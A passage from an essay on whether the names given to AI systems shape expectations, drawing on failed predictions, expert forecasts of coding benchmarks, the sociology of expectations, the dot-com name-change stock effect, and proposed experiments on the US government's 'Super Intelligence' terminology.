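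Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a clearer prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By early 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. A model might have learned the answer from online discussion of LeCun's example, but later models also handle variations with other objects. LeCun was mistaken about what text contains. People seldom write that a cup moves with its table, but a learner can infer it from many other things they write. Bender and Koller made a similar mistake about their octopus and the bear.

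Famous failures show that both kinds happen, but not which is more common, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Asking many experts the same question in advance gives better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the hardest part of a test taken from programming contests. When the test's creators published it in June 2025, the leading models solved none of the hard problems at the first attempt. The median expert forecast for 2026 was 14 percent, but a model reached 33 percent on one set of problems. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

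Scores on this test vary between problem sets, so the forecast may have been less wrong than the two figures suggest. But the experts expected slower progress than there was, and they could not have made that mistake by misunderstanding "intelligence" or "AGI", because the question specified a test and a score. Better terminology would not have corrected their forecast, though the question's precise wording made the mistake easy to see.

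### How promises attract money and effort

Names could still affect what people do without changing many private opinions. The sociology of expectations studies how public promises about a technology influence the work on it. In a 2006 review of the field, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente called expectations "generative" because they attract interest and investment, give people roles, and make some lines of research look more legitimate than others.

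Van Lente described how a promise becomes an obligation. Researchers say a technology will soon do something useful, and a government or company funds them on that basis. Competitors start their own projects to avoid being left behind, even if they doubt the promise. Once enough organisations have joined, the promised result becomes a target, and a team that misses it has to explain why. Moore's law is a standard example. It began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chip makers later used a revised version to plan their products, which helped make it come true.

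A name can help in this process by grouping separate projects under one promise. Van Lente and Arie Rip studied "membrane technology", a label for thin barriers used in tasks as different as purifying water and treating kidney patients. They argued that people first used the phrase to announce a field that hardly existed, and that researchers and funders then created programmes and institutions for it. McCarthy explained in a similar way why "artificial intelligence" prevailed.

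The best evidence that a name alone can change how people invest comes from the stock market. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that changed to internet-related names, such as names ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than those of comparable companies. The gain was similar regardless of how much business a company did on the internet, so investors can hardly have been responding to the business itself.

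But the effect depended on how investors felt about internet companies. Cooper and other colleagues found that after internet shares crashed, companies gained value by removing ".com" from their names. The suffix had attracted investors in 1999 but put them off two years later, so its effect reflected what they already expected. The term "artificial intelligence" likewise went out of favour when the field's reputation fell and came back when it recovered.

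Hou and colleagues found a small sign that opinions can also affect people's own choice of words. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and those who read about catastrophic risks used more human-like language for the chatbot afterwards. The Bayes factor was only about 2.7, so the evidence is weak.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the names of AI systems reflect existing expectations more than they create them. A name can then spread an expectation to people who have little other information, such as a small investor or a driver in an unfamiliar car. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments measure effects over minutes, the historical evidence spans decades, and there is little evidence about periods in between. Names also tend to change when the technology or its reputation does, which makes their own effect hard to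 isolate.

The US government's adoption of "Super Intelligence" offers a better chance than usual to test whether names change expectations, because the official name changed on a known date while the systems stayed the same. Pollsters could ask the same people every few months what they expect AI to do, randomly using the old or new name, and compare the trend with answers from Canada. If names shape beliefs gradually, American expectations should diverge from Canadian ones, especially among people who often hear the new term.

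Measuring behaviour would be more useful still. An organisation that runs a chatbot could randomly label it "AI" for half its users and "SI" for the other half, then count how often each group checks an answer before acting on it. A federal agency would have trouble running this test now that its official wording has to be "Super Intelligence", but a state government or a company could.
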